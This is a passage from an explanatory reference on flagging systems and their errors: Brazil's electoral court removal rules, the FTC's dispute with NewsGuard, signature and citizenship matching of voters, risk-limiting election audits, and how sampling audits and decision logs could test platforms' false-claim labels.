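In Brazil, judges decide whether a claim is false. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, writes campaign rules and hears disputes about them. On 20 October 2022, ten days before the second round of the presidential election, it approved a resolution on false claims that kept reappearing after it had ordered their removal.

Once the court had found an item false, platforms had to take down identical copies without a new case. Peduzzi (2022) reports that they had two hours, which the court could cut to one on the eve of the vote. The fine for missing the deadline was at least 100,000 reais an hour. Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, explained that a person who wins a removal order and then finds identical copies can ask the court to extend the order to them.

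Because one decision can settle hundreds of disputes, this approach solves a problem that Meta's image bank and Europe's dispute bodies handled badly. It shares the risk that a mistake will reach every copy, which the TSE's later rules limit in two ways. Slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court in Mato Grosso, quote the article that binds lower judges to the TSE's earlier rulings. The article applies to rulings the TSE's judges make together, so one judge's hurried interim order does not bind everyone else. It also covers rulings that an item should stay up, so an author does not have to win the same argument in several courts.

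Judges and platforms still have to recognise a copy. The simplest case is an identical file, which software can find by its hash. The rules also refer to "substantial similarity", because people crop videos or change a few words to evade a ban. The Mato Grosso slides describe identity as the restrictive concept and similarity as the broader one. Using similarity catches more evasion, but it also risks the mistake that Meta tries to avoid by not matching reworded posts.

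For the 2026 elections, Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, told judges to consult a central repository of its decisions before acting on false claims about the voting system. The repository is a form of audit log that lets a judge in one state see how the court treated the same video in another. But it does not show how many copies platforms removed under those rulings, or how many removals were mistakes.

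During the 2026 campaign, a complainant likened a post to a deepfake, a realistic fabricated video or recording, and sought the post's removal, a ban on reposting it or anything substantially equivalent, blocking by hash, and advance warning to other platforms. Judge Mendonça granted only part of the request at the interim stage. To issue an interim order, a judge must find that the claim is probably valid and that waiting would risk harm. That risk is easy to show during a campaign, so an author's protection depends mostly on how seriously the judge examines whether the claim is valid.

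The court has also extended platforms' duties beyond copies, and they can be liable if they fail to immediately remove certain grave content in defined situations of risk. IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026) examines this duty alongside platforms' other election obligations. In July 2026 the TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set detailed rules for the compliance plans that platforms must submit, and exempted services such as non-profit encyclopedias. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-expression organisation, analysed a ban on certain synthetic content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It warned of the risks of reversing the burden of proof for irregular synthetic content, which would leave some Brazilian authors bearing that burden, as appellants do in Singapore.

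The TSE is more independent of the president and the ministers than India's fact-checking unit was. Its judges come mostly from Brazil's highest courts, and they publish reasoned decisions. But the rules specifically cover false claims about the voting machines, the electoral process and the electoral courts, and judges may order the removal of such claims without waiting for a complaint. On those subjects the court is judging criticism of itself, and Patel objected to the Indian rule because it let the government do the same. TSE decisions can be appealed only to the Supreme Federal Court, on constitutional questions, and three of that court's justices also sit on the TSE.

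The need for speed is the best argument for this arrangement. A false story that a polling place has closed can keep people from voting within hours, and no outside reviewer can act that fast. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported in August that the court revises its rules for each election based on the last one, so it can correct a bad rule before the next vote. But an author whose accurate post is removed just before a vote gains nothing useful from winning later. The court could ask judges who had no part in the original rulings to review a sample of its removals after each election, once the urgency has passed.

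### When officials act against the people who label

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has acted against organisations that rate the reliability of news. One is NewsGuard, the company that counted unlabeled false claims on X before the midterms. It also scores news sites and licenses the scores to businesses, including advertisers who want to avoid appearing beside unreliable reporting.

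Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He later became chairman, and on 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts, went back to 2018, and covered topics including how NewsGuard reached its ratings and who its customers were. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026 it asked the FTC to withdraw the demand, and in February it sued, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

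In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) relied on *Moody*, the 2024 Supreme Court case about platforms' right to select speech, for the principle that government may not decide the proper balance of private expression. It said the FTC was punishing it because officials thought its ratings unfair to conservatives. NewsGuard responded that it applied transparent, apolitical criteria and that outlets across the political spectrum had complained about low scores.

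In March the FTC rejected NewsGuard's request to quash the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that this was an ordinary competition inquiry into whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to use the same lists to withhold advertising. The demand sent to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding, and some had gone to organisations that had published nothing like its ratings. He added that NewsGuard had not changed what it published in the nine months since.

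This argument is serious because competitors who agree on whom to boycott can break competition law whatever their motive. But Ferguson wrote the decision, including the part on whether his own statements showed an intention to retaliate, and he concluded that they did not. The FTC had to go to court to enforce the demand, so a judge would eventually have reviewed it, but by then NewsGuard would have borne most of the cost. NewsGuard said its legal expenses had already exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

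In April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had dealt with the issues behind the demand. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* celebrated the withdrawal, while NewsGuard said the settlement made its position worse.

The settlement supports NewsGuard. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) forbids Dentsu to agree with rival ad agencies on which publishers to avoid. Even without such an agreement, Dentsu may not rely on lists that separate publishers by "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or by a third party's journalistic standards. An individual advertiser may still ask for such a list, but Dentsu may not offer one client's list to another. The order lasts ten years.

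NewsGuard had no part in these settlements. Dentsu admitted no wrongdoing, gave up its right to appeal and promised to help the FTC defend the order if an outsider challenged it. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, which it described as the last of the six biggest agencies to come under such an order. A rater that wants to sell through those agencies now depends on advertisers who know to ask for its ratings.

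Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had more success fighting a similar demand. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), a district judge blocked the demand in August 2025 as a "straightforward First Amendment violation", and a divided appeals panel left that order in place. In May 2026 Media Matters dropped its case after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

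NewsGuard has no such promise. In April District Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed and argued in June that the FTC was restricting its speech by burdening it financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). On 6 October 2026 a federal appeals panel in Washington pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the first agency settlement had caused, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports. If NewsGuard loses on that point, the restrictions on the agencies will stay in force while the lower court considers whether they are lawful.

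## Election offices that flag voters by matching records

American election offices use a process much like claim matching. A clerk or a computer compares two records about a voter, such as two signatures. If they differ, the office rejects the ballot or cancels the registration unless the voter fixes the problem in time. As government bodies, election offices owe voters due process, and judges and auditors have examined the offices' flags far more closely than anyone has examined a platform's labels.

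### How an office checks a signature

In Washington State everybody votes by mail, and each voter signs the return envelope. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington’s Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) describes what happens next:

1. A trained county employee compares the signature with those on file, which come from registration forms and driver's licences.
2. If the employee doubts the match, other officials look at it. If they share the doubt, the ballot becomes "challenged".
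3. The county writes to the voter. Three days before it certifies the election, it phones anyone who has not replied.
4. The voter has until certification, three weeks after a general election, to confirm or update the signature.
5. The county canvassing board makes the final decision.

Steps 3 and 4 are known as notice and cure. Some offices use software for the first comparison, including offices in Colorado, Florida, Oregon and, at the time of the audit, one Washington county. The software reports whether two scanned signatures match, with a confidence level, and staff review the ones it flags. Colorado law requires two election judges from different parties to review doubtful signatures. Independent figures on how often the software flags genuine signatures are hard to find, which is a serious gap given how many ballots it checks.

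### Saucedo v. Gardner

In New Hampshire, a local elected official called a moderator used to compare the signature on a voter's absentee ballot application with the one on the ballot envelope, and reject the ballot if they seemed to come from different people. The decision was final. Nobody told the voter, who could find out only by checking a state website after the election.

In the 2016 general election, moderators rejected 275 of 78,430 absentee ballots this way. One belonged to Mary Saucedo, who is blind. She and two other voters sued, and a federal district judge in New Hampshire ruled for them in *Saucedo v. Gardner* (2018), applying the three factors from *Mathews*.

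On the private interest, the state argued that nobody has a constitutional right to vote by absentee ballot. The judge replied that once a state invites people to vote this way, it must treat their ballots fairly, and gave the private interest significant weight.

Moderators rejected only 0.35% of absentee ballots, which the state cited as evidence that the risk of error was low, but that rate does not measure how many of the rejections were wrong. The deputy secretary of state knew of no sign that the rejected voters were ineligible. A handwriting expert, whom the state did not contradict, testified that examiners normally want at least ten sample signatures, while moderators had one. He added that untrained people are more likely to reject a genuine signature than to accept a forged one.

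Moderators also applied different standards. One rejected a ballot only if the signatures were "drastically different", while another sometimes accepted a ballot if one or two letters were similar in style. Moderators in two consecutively numbered Portsmouth wards rejected 5.21% and 0.43% of absentee ballots. The state did not monitor these rates.

The judge thought extra procedure would have helped a great deal, because the application form already had spaces for a phone number and an email address. Moderators were already looking beyond the signatures for evidence that might keep a ballot from being rejected, so they could ask the voter. One moderator had instead confirmed a rejection because an assistant remembered the voter's signature from medical documents.

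The third factor was the state's interest in preventing fraud and avoiding expense. The state cited two cases of absentee fraud, and signature matching had caught neither. The plaintiffs estimated that about 740 people had lost their votes because of signature matching over three elections. Phone calls would not have been much of a burden, since only five of 318 polling places had rejected ten or more ballots. The judge called this "an easy fix" and barred the state from enforcing the signature rule.

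In *Lemons v. Bradbury* (2008), a federal appeals court applied the same test but reached the opposite result, upholding Oregon's signature checks on referendum petitions without requiring notice to each signer. Officials there might handle more than 100,000 signatures, the public could watch and object, and several people reviewed each rejection. Losing a petition signature also harms a person less than losing a vote. By the same reasoning, a platform that labels many claims can be excused from hearing every author, but only if it has other checks on its mistakes.

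### Correct decisions and unequal results

Washington has all the steps that New Hampshire lacked, and its auditors still found large differences between voters. In the 2020 general election, counties rejected 0.72% of ballots, not counting late ones.

| Group of voters | Ballots rejected, 2020 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.63% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.24% |
| Hispanic | 1.57% |
| Native American | 1.59% |
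| Black | 2.49% |
| Aged 18–21 | 2.68% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.17% |

Washington does not record voters' race, so the auditors estimated it from surnames and addresses. After they adjusted for age, income and other factors, Black voters were still about twice as likely as white voters to have their ballots rejected. Rejection rates varied even more by county. Ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for mismatched signatures as ballots in another.

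The auditors then checked more than 7,200 signatures themselves, using software first and trained people for the doubtful cases. They estimated that 98.7% of county decisions were appropriate and found no evidence that reviewers were biased against any racial group. The Spokesman-Review reports that the auditors agreed with 98% of the rejections they reviewed.

This is reassuring about the reviewers, but the auditors judged only whether two signatures looked alike, not whether the voter had signed the envelope. Among the ten counties they studied closely, voters cured 65% of challenged ballots in the counties with low rejection rates and 50% in the others. So although officials had usually followed the rule correctly, at least half of the challenged ballots came from the right person, including some from voters who had forgotten to sign.

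The test for bias also covered only the reviewers' decisions, mainly on the few signatures that were hard to judge. Unequal results could have other causes, such as old signatures on file or letters that never reach people who move often. Nobody could tell from the audit whether they did, and the state commissioned a further study from the University of Washington, according to the broadcaster NWPB. Only a record of decisions broken down by group and by county could have revealed the unequal results.

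More recent figures suggest the problem persists. In the 2024 general election, Washington rejected 0.94% of ballots, more than 24,000 of them for mismatched signatures, according to Beihl's *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights*. The 0.94% probably includes late ballots, so it isn't comparable with the auditors' 0.72%.

### Citizenship flags

Only citizens may vote in American federal elections. States can check citizenship with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a 40-year-old Department of Homeland Security (DHS) database service originally used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Until 2025, a state could look up only one person at a time and needed that person's immigration number, which people born in the United States do not have.

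In May 2025 DHS began accepting Social Security numbers and whole spreadsheets of names for SAVE checks. According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), SAVE first checks each person against Social Security records. If those do not confirm citizenship, it can search 16 other federal systems, and then an analyst checks by hand. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship either, the state is supposed to ask the voter for proof.

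Social Security records are the weak point because many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and their records may never be updated. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, state election chiefs warned DHS in December 2025 that older Americans, naturalized citizens and married women who had changed their names were at risk.

Their warning was reasonable, because local officials were already finding citizens on the lists.

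| Place | Voters flagged | Found to be citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 |
| Duval County, Texas | 3 | 3 |
| Charlotte County, Florida | 15 | at least 2 |

The Travis County figures come from The Washington Times (2026), the Duval figures from The Texas Tribune and the Charlotte figures from PolitiFact. Reporting in The Texas Tribune found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters across 29 Texas counties. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the flagged voters were citizens. The clerk found that her staff had helped one of those citizens register at his naturalization ceremony.

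These numbers are small and may not be typical, because journalists look for places where things went wrong. The best overall figure for the share of flagged people who are citizens is 22%, from an examination of the program described in News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). The government reports flagging 28,635 people among more than 65 million voters. If 22% of those flagged were citizens, that would be about 6,300 people.

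That would be roughly one voter in 10,000. The hypothetical labeling system that got 73% of its labels wrong flagged 5% of true posts, a rate 500 times higher. Even so, 22% of the voter flags would be mistakes, because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare. The actual share may be higher, since some flagged citizens never respond and nobody learns that they were citizens.

Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old who lives near Dallas, received one of these notices in November 2025. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) quotes the county's letter to him: "you might not be a United States citizen". He had 30 days to send proof, such as a passport or a naturalization certificate, or the county would cancel his registration. He could have it reinstated by supplying the proof later. Nel is a citizen and had voted early in the state election of 4 November.

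The letter was a fairly good notice because it explained what the problem was, where the information had come from and what would fix it. But it put the work on him, when his county might have been able to check its own files. Utah officials did the checking themselves, starting with about 2 million voters and using driver's licence records to narrow the doubtful cases to 71,314. SAVE reduced these to 8,836, and staff went through the files until 486 remained. They could confirm one noncitizen, who had never voted.

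### The government's defence

In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE, ruling that it shared personal data unlawfully. In September the Supreme Court allowed it to resume while the case continues, over the dissent of its three liberal justices, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

The government told the justices that SAVE does not disqualify anybody. It can report that it cannot confirm a person's citizenship, but never that the person is not a citizen, and the state decides what to do. DHS's standard agreement requires states to seek further verification and to provide notice and a hearing, or other due process, before removing a voter. The government also said the update improved SAVE, because the old version could confirm far fewer citizens.

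The last point is probably right for any single search. But states now run tens of millions of searches they did not run before, so a more accurate tool can still put more citizens at risk. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting from the Supreme Court's order, objected that the majority had not considered such harms.

SAVE's replies express only uncertainty, but officials have presented them as definite findings. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) announced that the review had identified "2,549 noncitizen registrants". *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reported that most of them had applied to register and were still "pending", so they were not registered voters. In August DHS acknowledged that its totals had been too high. A label on a claim can go wrong in the same way if the system returns "could not verify" and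 readers are shown "false".

States are also not entirely free to ignore a flag. OPB's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026) quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, threatening local election officials with fines and prison if they did not respond adequately to DHS's information. Federal officials later told Nevada that they had referred no state election official for prosecution. Still, an official who fears punishment only for leaving a flagged voter on the rolls tends to remove doubtful cases, much as a platform facing liability tends to delete doubtful posts.

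SAVE is unreliable but valuable as an initial screen, according to a December 2026 report covered in Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026). Utah's experience supports this, since SAVE cleared almost nine-tenths of the doubtful names there before anyone had to look at a file. The flags had not led to large purges by late September 2026, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

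### Before or after the person is heard

States differ on when a citizenship flag takes effect. The Associated Press' *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026) reports that some give flagged voters a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspend their registration immediately. Missouri told clerks to bar flagged voters before anyone had checked them. An official conceded that this objection was a "good point" when reporters raised it.

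Before the 2024 election, Alabama made 3,251 voter registrations inactive without first confirming that the voters were ineligible. It used a list of people to whom DHS had once issued noncitizen identification numbers, which can include immigrants who have since become citizens. The state later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of the voters, or 64%, were eligible, according to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*.

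Election offices have almost no reason to act on a flagged registration before checking it. If an office flags someone in March and the next election is in November, it can spend months checking before that person could cast an unlawful vote. Waiting is a problem only near an election, and federal law forbids systematic removals in the last 90 days. States and the Trump administration dispute whether that ban covers noncitizens.

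Mail ballots work differently because officials flag them after the voter has cast them. Washington State can still hear from the voter before deciding whether to reject the ballot, since it doesn't certify the result for three weeks and can add the ballot to the count once the voter fixes the problem.

But giving people a chance to respond first does not protect them if election offices treat silence as an admission. The League of Women Voters, which brought the SAVE lawsuit, identified four of its members, all naturalized citizens, whom Texas had asked for proof of citizenship. Two supplied it. The other two did not, and they were still off the rolls in September 2026. People may leave a letter unanswered because they moved, were ill or mistook it for a scam.

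### What the choice looks like for labels

A platform cannot wait for months, because people read most posts within hours. Suppose a system wants to label a post and could either do so now or hold off while it hears the author. Let e be the error rate, m the harm from one person reading a false post with no label, and w the harm from one person reading a true post with a false label. If N people will read the post during the wait, the expected harm is:

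- label now: e × N × w
- hear the author first: (1 − e) × N × m

Labeling first does less harm when the error rate e is below m / (m + w), where m is the harm of a missing label and w is the harm of a wrong one. The number of readers cancels out, so a post's popularity increases the possible harm but doesn't change which choice is better. If the two harms are equal, the system should label first whenever more than half of its labels are right. If a wrong label does four times as much harm as a missing one, it should label first only when its error rate is below 20%.

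By that standard, the system with a 73% error rate should always hear the author first. So should the improved version with a 21% error rate, but the one with an 18% error rate need not. The calculation leaves out people who read the post after the wait, and it assumes that the hearing gets the answer right, which is optimistic. It does show why the question can't be settled without knowing the error rate.

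The harm w also depends on what comes with the label. It is relatively small for a notice with a link and much larger for a drastic cut in reach. The reasoning about voter registrations applies almost exactly to a third case, account penalties. Meta's 90-day restrictions would work just as well if they began a week later, so Meta loses very little by hearing the author before it records a strike.

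A platform could therefore attach the notice at once, give the author a short time to respond before cutting the post's reach, and hold back the strike until any appeal is over. To be accurate while the author still has time to respond, the notice would have to read something like "Fact-checkers are reviewing this claim" rather than "False."

Platforms would also need to tell authors about the problem quickly. In the Washington audit, only two of the ten counties phoned or emailed voters within a day of challenging their ballots, although a letter can easily take a week. Platforms can reach most authors in seconds, so the delay would come mainly from the people who read the replies. Facebook's median of five and a half days for an appeal would be far too slow.

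### Where the comparison fails

Anthony Nel could settle his case with a document, but someone whose post is labeled false for saying that a vaccine trial was badly run, or that a new tax will reduce employment, usually has nothing comparable to show. Two fact-checkers may also reach different verdicts from the same evidence, as the comparisons with Grok found.

Voters are also the best witnesses to their own signatures and citizenship, which is why the judge in New Hampshire thought a phone call would be valuable. Authors are seldom the best witnesses on medicine or economics, but they do know whether they were joking, quoting somebody or describing last year's flood rather than this year's, and they may have the original photograph or the document they relied on. Many of the mistakes in claim matching involve facts like these, so notice and cure would suit them well.

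Incentives also differ between voter rolls and false-claim labels. A citizen and an honest election office both want the rolls to be correct, and a noncitizen who sends in a forged certificate risks prosecution. Somebody who spreads a false story for money can answer every notice with a plausible denial at no risk, and the story gains readers with each hour of delay. If a platform paused its labels for any reply, it would encourage such denials. It would need to pause only for evidence that a reviewer can check quickly, such as a link to the full video, and stop pausing for accounts that have abused the delay.

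## Election audits: testing a count without trusting the machine

After an election office accepts a ballot, a scanner usually counts it. A faulty or hacked scanner could give thousands of votes to the wrong candidate, and no voter would have a reason to complain. Labeling systems have a similar weakness, because most people whose claims are wrongly labeled never appeal. To detect scanner errors, election offices keep the paper ballots and have people check a random selection by hand.

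### The checks around a count

Practice varies between American states, but a count usually goes through these stages:

1. Before the election, officials run test ballots with known totals through the machines, in sessions open to the public.
2. Once people have voted, workers seal the ballots in containers and sign a form whenever a container changes hands. This record is the chain of custody.
3. Rival parties send observers to watch the counting.
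4. In the canvass, local officials compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, settle doubtful ballots and add up the final totals.
5. In the audit, people examine some of the paper to see whether it supports the machines' result.
6. If the result is very close, staff may recount every ballot.

One reason to audit an election is that a machine can pass its test and still fail on election day (Walker, *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*, 2026). All 50 states and Washington, D.C. audit their elections in some way (MIT Election Lab, *Post-election audits*). Many states also require a recount when the margin is below about 0.5% (*Bayesian Tabulation Audits*, 2018).

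A risk-limiting audit adjusts the amount of checking to the result, whereas an audit that always checks, say, 1% of the ballots does too much work after a landslide and too little after a close race. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2007. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) defines it by a guarantee that, if the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result before it becomes final is no higher than a known figure, the risk limit. Sixteen states use such audits, according to Texas officials quoted in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

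### The arithmetic of a risk-limiting audit

The simplest version is ballot polling, in which auditors draw single ballots at random and read them. Suppose the machines report that the winner beat the only other candidate 55–45, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.10 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.90 for each ballot for the loser. When the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. If it never reaches 20, they eventually count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result.

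The multipliers are twice each candidate's reported share (2 × 0.55 and 2 × 0.45), and 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to favour either candidate, so the average multiplier is (1.10 + 0.90) / 2 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. At most one such gambler in 20 can ever reach $20, because otherwise the gamblers would average more than $1. If the reported winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance of reaching 20 is smaller still. The auditors therefore have at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong winner.

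In most statistical tests, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes false conclusions more likely. This rule accounts for repeated checks, so auditors can draw another round of ballots whenever they need to, as Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) show in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*.

If the reported result is right, the score tends to rise. A sample of 100 ballots that splits 55–45 takes it to about 1.65, and a sample of 600 with the same split takes it to just over 20. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the average number of ballots needed. With two candidates, a winner's share of s and a risk limit of α, it is approximately:

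[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2 − 2s)]

| Reported result | Winner's ballot | Loser's ballot | Ballots expected at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | × 1.20 | × 0.80 | about 150 |
| 55–45 | × 1.10 | × 0.90 | about 610 |
| 52–48 | × 1.04 | × 0.96 | about 3,800 |
| 51–49 | × 1.02 | × 0.98 | about 15,000 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of ballots auditors need to check. The formula does not include the number of people who voted. Texas is auditing a US Senate race that James Talarico won by 12 percentage points, or about 1.19 million votes, and ballot polling would need only around 420 ballots to confirm the result. Most statewide races also need only small samples. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012), the paper that introduced this scoring rule, looked at 255 state presidential contests and found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

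These are averages, and Ottoboni and colleagues put the sample needed for a 90% chance of finishing at two to four times that size. The rule can also force a full count when the reported winner is correct but the reported share is too high. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a reported 70–30 result that was really 60–40. Each ballot for the winner would multiply the score by 1.40 and each ballot for the loser by 0.60, so the score would tend to shrink even though three ballots in five favour the winner. The full count wastes effort but does not confirm a wrong result.

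According to Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020), every risk-limiting audit needs voter-marked paper ballots, a list of their locations, a random draw, an intact chain of custody and people to read the ballots. Officials often generate the random numbers by rolling dice in public, so that nobody can choose which ballots the auditors see.

### What Georgia found in 2020

Georgia's machine count in the 2020 presidential election showed Joe Biden beating Donald Trump by 0.3%. With a lead that small, ballot polling could have required a sample of nearly a million ballots. Officials decided that finding them would be more trouble than counting everything, so all 159 counties counted their ballots by hand, just over 5 million in total. *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), from VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the audit software, gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857. The total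 differed from the machine count by about 0.1%, and no county's margin moved by more than 0.73%. Observers from the Carter Center (2021), an Atlanta nonprofit that monitors elections, commended the process and thought it should increase confidence in the state's elections.

Stark strongly disagreed. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (Stark, 2024), he compared Fulton County's spreadsheet of results with the tally sheets its counting teams had filled in. The county, which includes most of Atlanta, had 1,927 sheets but only 1,916 rows in the spreadsheet. He identified 11 sheets, with more than 3,900 votes, that were missing from the official total. He also found ballots that the county had scanned twice in the first machine count and three times in the machine recount.

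In *2020 general election risk limiting audit*, the Georgia Secretary of State described the differences as well within normal human error, citing a 2012 study that found hand-count errors of up to 2%. Stark replied that the study was done in a laboratory and that its highest error rates came from a kind of printout Georgia does not use. Biden led by 706 votes on the 11 missing sheets, so including them would have widened his lead. Stark has no evidence that the wrong candidate won, but he argues that Georgia kept such poor track of its ballots that nobody can prove the right one did. He says an audit can only "tie a bow around" an election that officials have already run well.

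He also objects to the paper ballots. Georgia requires in-person voters to choose on a touchscreen, which prints a sheet with a QR code for the scanner and text for the voter. If the device printed the wrong name and the voter did not notice, a perfect hand count would repeat the mistake. Research suggests that few voters check the sheet carefully. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, election workers in the 2024 audit read the text rather than the code. This would expose a device whose code and text disagreed, but not one that printed the same wrong name in both.

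Both assessments are valid, because the 2020 count is good evidence that the scanners did not misread the paper but much weaker evidence that the paper was complete. Stark could find the missing sheets only because Georgia had published images of them alongside the spreadsheet, which is more than most platforms publish about their labels.

### Later audits and the question of independence

For the 2024 presidential election, Georgia counted randomly chosen batches of ballots by hand and compared each count with the machine's total. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports that 381 of the 442 batches matched exactly. The rest were off by small amounts, which officials attributed largely to human error in the hand count. Capitol Beat's *Raffensperger signs off on presidential election results* (2024) reports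 that staff counted over 700,000 ballots and that the hand tally gave Trump 11 more votes and Kamala Harris six fewer than the machine count. In November 2026, the state audited 20 contests at once and found a 99.98% match across about 1.05 million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

Counting whole batches is inefficient. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, but Stark (2023) calculated that auditors could have reached the same conclusion by comparing about 1,300 individual cards.

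The Carter Center's *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) describes the audit in four counties, where the Center's observers found the work highly credible but saw gaps in custody. Fulton County divided its largest batches into stacks and kept no record of which team had which stack. Paulding County counted its batches before the official audit day, with no observers from the Center present. The Center warned that an audit with lapses like these might not reassure people in a more contentious election.

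In *Auditing the Audits*, written for an advocacy group that disputes the rigour of the 2024 audits, Griffiths (2026) objects that the officials who run American elections usually also certify them, whereas public companies must hire outside auditors. The criticism is partly fair, because Georgia's counting teams are election staff and so their review is not independent. But rival parties may watch, the dice roll is public, and the state publishes its batch totals, so outsiders can check much of the audit themselves.

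None of this persuaded everyone. The FBI seized Fulton County's 2020 ballots in 2026, and in November a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy of the records, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026) reports that a judge halted the handover a day later. Anyone who recounts those ballots now will also have to show what happened to them after they left the county's custody.

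### Drawing labels instead of ballots

A platform could use the same method to test its labels. Auditors would draw labels at random, and a panel would judge each claim without knowing what the system had decided. If a share e of all labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn labels are all right is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct labels in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if the panel finds no mistakes in 59 labels, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 labels without a mistake. As with ballots, the total hardly matters. A sample of 59 is enough whether a platform has applied 10,000 labels or 17 million, the number Meta applied on Facebook in Europe in half a year.

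If the panel finds one wrong label, the auditors cannot simply start over with another 59. They could decide beforehand to allow one mistake in 93 labels, or two in 124. They could also keep a running score, as in ballot polling, which lets them go on drawing for as long as they like. To test for an error rate below 5% when they expect about 1%, they would start from 1, multiply by 1.042 (0.99/0.95) for each right label and by 0.2 (0.01/0.05) for each wrong one, and stop when the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1%, this takes about 120 labels on average.

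Stark used random sampling in much this way to test the Fulton County critics' claim that 916 sets of images each showed the same hand-marked ballot more than once. He checked 100 sets at random and confirmed 98, which gave 95% confidence that at least 891 of the 916 were real duplicates. Neither side had to check all 916 or trust the other about the rest.

The panel must not see the system's verdict, or its own judgment will tend to drift towards that verdict. In 2024, for example, Fulton County required the hand tally of each batch to match the machine tally exactly, although the audit rules did not. Workers recounted large batches until the numbers agreed, so the hand tally was no longer an independent check on the machine.

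The sample should also include posts with no label. Otherwise the panel would know that the system had labeled every post under review as false. Unlabeled posts also let auditors find missing labels as well as wrong ones. Without them, a platform that never labeled its owner's false posts could still get a perfect score.

Missing labels are harder to measure. The invented platform at the start of this reference left 933,000 posts unlabeled, of which 2,000 were false. A random sample of 1,000 unlabeled posts would include about two false ones. Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily from posts that many people saw or reported, then weighting the results to match those posts' share of all unlabeled posts. To check for capture, they could sample posts separately from the owner, the governing party, its rivals and large advertisers, and compare how often each group's false posts went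 unlabeled.

### What the log must hold

An audit needs a record that the platform cannot tidy up beforehand. For each decision, labeled or not, the log would need at least the following:

| Entry | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|
| The claim, with a copy of the whole post | Authors edit and delete posts, so the original may be gone when the auditors look |
| The evidence, as the system retrieved it | Web pages change, and the panel has to see what the system had |
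| The versions of the model, its instructions and the rule | One update can shift thousands of verdicts |
| The time of each step | A claim may have been true when somebody wrote it, and a rule may have changed just before a vote |
| The reviewer, under a permanent code | The code protects people's names but exposes someone who never overrules the software |
| Every later change, who made it and why | Outsiders could then see changes like the strikes that Facebook staff deleted |

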